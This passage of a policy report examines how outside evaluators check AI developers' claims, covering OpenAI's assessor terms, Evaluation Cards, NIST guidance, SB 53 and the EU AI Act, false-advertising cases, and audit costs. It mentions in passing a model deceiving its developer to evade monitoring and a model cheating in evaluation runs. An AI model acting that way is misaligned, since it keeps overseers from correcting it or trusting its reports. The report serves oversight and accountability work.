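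Under Apollo's terms, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

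Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Zvi welcomes the arrangement and the choice of assessors, but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

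The choice of interviewees may matter more than the redactions, because Apollo can tell readers about a document that OpenAI removed but can't report what an employee it never met would have said.

### Standards for reporting results

Better reporting standards could help readers even without an auditor. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards to gather what is publicly known about a result and show what is missing. Each card gives four signals.

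| Signal | Question | How the card answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else repeat the test? | Lists missing settings, such as temperature and the limit on output length |
| Completeness | Is the benchmark well documented? | Gives the share of 28 items that have an entry, such as the benchmark's goals and known limitations |
| Provenance | Who reported the result? | Separates developers' own results from outsiders', and lists known risks of the benchmark |
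| Comparability | Can readers compare this score with others? | Flags gaps of more than 5% between reports, along with differences in how the tests were run |

The median benchmark had entries for 10.7% of the items. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings in their entries, while outsiders gave 16.6% on average. No benchmark's record linked to a plan the evaluator had registered in advance.

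When more than one organisation had reported the same metric for a model, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. But the threshold doesn't account for chance. Suppose two organisations each run a 100-task benchmark on a model with a 60% chance of solving each task. If 5% means five percentage points, their scores would differ by more than that nearly half the time by chance, and about 11% of the time with 500 tasks. A difference above the threshold is therefore a reason to check the settings and the size of the test, not a sign that someone reported falsely.

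A card also doesn't prove that its entries are true. A developer that invented a score could invent the temperature setting too. Complete records do make a false report riskier, because a sceptic can use them to repeat the test.

Several bodies are writing guidance for evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and openness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, issued a best-practice document in July.

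In the United States, the standards agency NIST released a draft on benchmark testing in January. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the work into choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion document from CAISI, the agency's AI centre, recommends statistical models that account for differences between questions. In the simplest version, a model with ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability *p*, where

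log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

Fitting *a* and *d* to all the answers lets an evaluator estimate how much a score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. CAISI tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a later NIST draft, a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment in November. "SI" is superintelligence, and "uplift" means how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes that CAISI's new name includes "superintelligence". NIST's benchmark guidance is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without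 breaking any rule.

NIST has also begun running tests itself. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* explains that outside experts can submit new questions and developers can submit models. NIST then tests the models without letting anyone train on the questions. This reduces contamination and prevents developers from controlling the test, but it covers only developers who choose to take part.

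### Laws against false statements

California already had some requirements for AI companies when two critics complained about the lack of rules after the Hugging Face incident, but their complaints were close to the truth about federal law. The Indian Express quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, saying that AI companies faced "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained that companies still report such incidents voluntarily.

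| Law | Who it binds | What counts as a breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. For large developers, also one about compliance with their own safety framework | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
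| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Mainly large developers of such models | False statements, or failure to file required reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from the European Commission, or refusal of access for an evaluation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
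| US securities law | Companies and people who raise money or give investment advice | A materially false or misleading statement to investors or clients | Fines, repayment of gains and, for criminal fraud, prison |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision | Usually an order to stop, then over $50,000 for each breach of the order |

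SB 53 counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It considers a risk catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon. The law therefore covers a company that denies its model can help build such a weapon when its own tests found that it can, but it would not normally cover a company that published only the best of ten scores on a coding test.

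Under SB 53, a mistaken statement isn't a breach if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so a company that published a risk report written by an AI agent without checking it might struggle to show that its statements were reasonable, even if it believed them. Because the test applies to the company, it partly avoids the difficult question of what the agent intended.

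The state also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to hire any. They may redact trade secrets and security information if they explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years. Another provision protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a violation. This provision could be the most useful for catching fabrication, since an employee may know about a test the company never disclosed.

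Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's deadline will be 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Federal proposals such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act had not become law when Subramanyam spoke in September.

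The EU's rules go further because the Commission can fine a company for negligence as well as intent, and the maximum fine rises with the company's turnover. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whereas $1 million would be about 0.005% of that. But the provision on misleading information covers only what a company gives the Commission, so a misleading launch announcement would have to be handled under other laws, such as advertising law.

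The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft rules that would extend this to the model's weights, the computers it runs on and every level of access the company's employees have. Altman promised roughly this access, but OpenAI's assessors did not get it.

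Developers of the most powerful models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate each such model unless it is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or the company can't find qualified evaluators after a proper search. The code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so a dispute like the one over OpenAI's terms could also arise in Europe.

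Under the code, signatories also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random transcripts would have only a 41% chance of including a run where it cheated, compared with 96% for 30 transcripts. The office also has to trust that the company chose the samples at random.

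### Cases over exaggerated AI products

Most of the enforcement so far has used laws that don't mention AI.

| Company and authority | Claim | What the authority alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 2024 | They used AI in their investment services | The claims about their use of AI were false or misleading | Penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 |
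| Presto Automation, SEC, 2025 | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | An order to stop, no fine |
| Nate, SEC and Justice Department, 2025 | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Contractors completed them by hand | Fraud charges against the founder, who had raised over $42 million |
| DoNotPay, Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 2025 | It offered a "robot lawyer" | It had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer | $193,000 |
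| Workado, FTC, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | A test on general text found 53% | An order to have evidence for future claims, no fine |
| Pieces Technologies, Texas attorney general, 2024 | Its medical AI made severe errors less than once in 100,000 outputs | The figure was probably inaccurate | A settlement with disclosure rules, no fine |

Workado's case is the closest to a benchmark dispute. The FTC alleged that the model behind the detector had learned to classify only academic writing, so a high score on that kind of text might have been accurate. The claim was misleading because the company advertised the score to people who wanted to check blog posts and other everyday text. Advertising a result from an unrepresentative test can therefore break consumer law even if the result wasn't fabricated.

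The main US rule against securities fraud requires intent or extreme recklessness, although investment advisers can be liable for some claims they make negligently. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and it expects advertisers to have evidence before they make a claim. The FTC's standard suits AI-generated evidence because a company can't defend an unsupported number by saying it believed its AI agent.

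These cases mostly involved small companies and simple discrepancies, such as people doing work that a company attributed to AI. None was about a leading developer's evaluation report. Proving that a laboratory had misled customers by choosing a favourable harness would be much harder, because the score would be real and the laboratory could point to a footnote disclosing the settings.

### Findings that have to stay secret

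Some true claims are too dangerous to publish with their evidence. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the companies' unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or describe the methods, because an attacker could use either.

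Outsiders have some reasons to believe the companies. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. The companies also brought forward their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027. That is a costly step to take for publicity, though they would have had to switch eventually.

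The confirmation is a real second check only if the agency's mathematicians worked through the argument themselves. If they relied on the American account, their confirmation would repeat any mistake in it. The agency does have expertise that few other bodies can match, and no obvious reason to exaggerate the abilities of two American companies' models.

The agency's statement supports the claim that the mathematical weakness exists, but it does not confirm what the models can do. To judge that, outsiders would need the same details as for OpenAI's mathematical proofs, such as how much help people gave and how many problems the models attempted. A government could also check those facts by examining the transcripts in secret and publishing only its findings.

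A company with a practical attack could prove that it works without explaining it. The agency could create a new key and ask the company to forge a signature with it. Guessing would have almost no chance of success, so a valid forgery would be nearly conclusive. This test wouldn't work if the weakness still takes too much computing to exploit, as may be the case here, but the agency could try a smaller key. The company could also publish a hash of its written argument now and release the argument once people have replaced the weak algorithms.

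The same problem arises in ordinary safety testing. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute wants as much openness as possible, but would let evaluators withhold details about weapons, cyberattacks or ways around a model's safeguards. This compromise is reasonable if someone outside the company has seen the withheld details.

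### What independent checking costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These costs could seriously burden a small developer but would hardly matter to a large one. Unusual incidents may cost more to investigate. The three investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing in six days, as much as an entire level 1 audit might cost.

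Delay is harder to avoid. If a company releases a new model every two months, a four-month assessment of one release will finish when the company is two releases ahead. A company could wait for the result, but it would lose sales to rivals that didn't. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of the company's work as often as it changes, with an annual review of management, a new check at each major release and automatic monitoring of the live system. METR defends informal arrangements partly because they are faster, letting evaluators try out methods without the friction of formal oversight.

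Deeper access also gives more people a chance to leak or steal secrets. Companies already manage this risk when they let accountants or possible buyers examine their books. An AI auditor could work on the company's premises with a monitored computer, or run tests inside a secure enclave. Confidentiality is therefore a good reason to control how an auditor sees the evidence, but a weaker reason to refuse access.

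The most serious problem is that evaluators depend on developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their results and add expertise. A company that decides when an assessment is appropriate can also avoid an evaluator it previously found too critical. METR refuses payment to protect its independence, but it still needs developers to invite it.

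Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator relies on the company it is testing. But the Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money, so the evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. Brundage and colleagues would go further and, from level 3 upwards, bar auditors from taking money from the companies they audit. They also want a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

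Neither proposal would force a company to grant access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. That works only if customers or regulators demand a clean audit. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a developer that refuses to let it evaluate a model.
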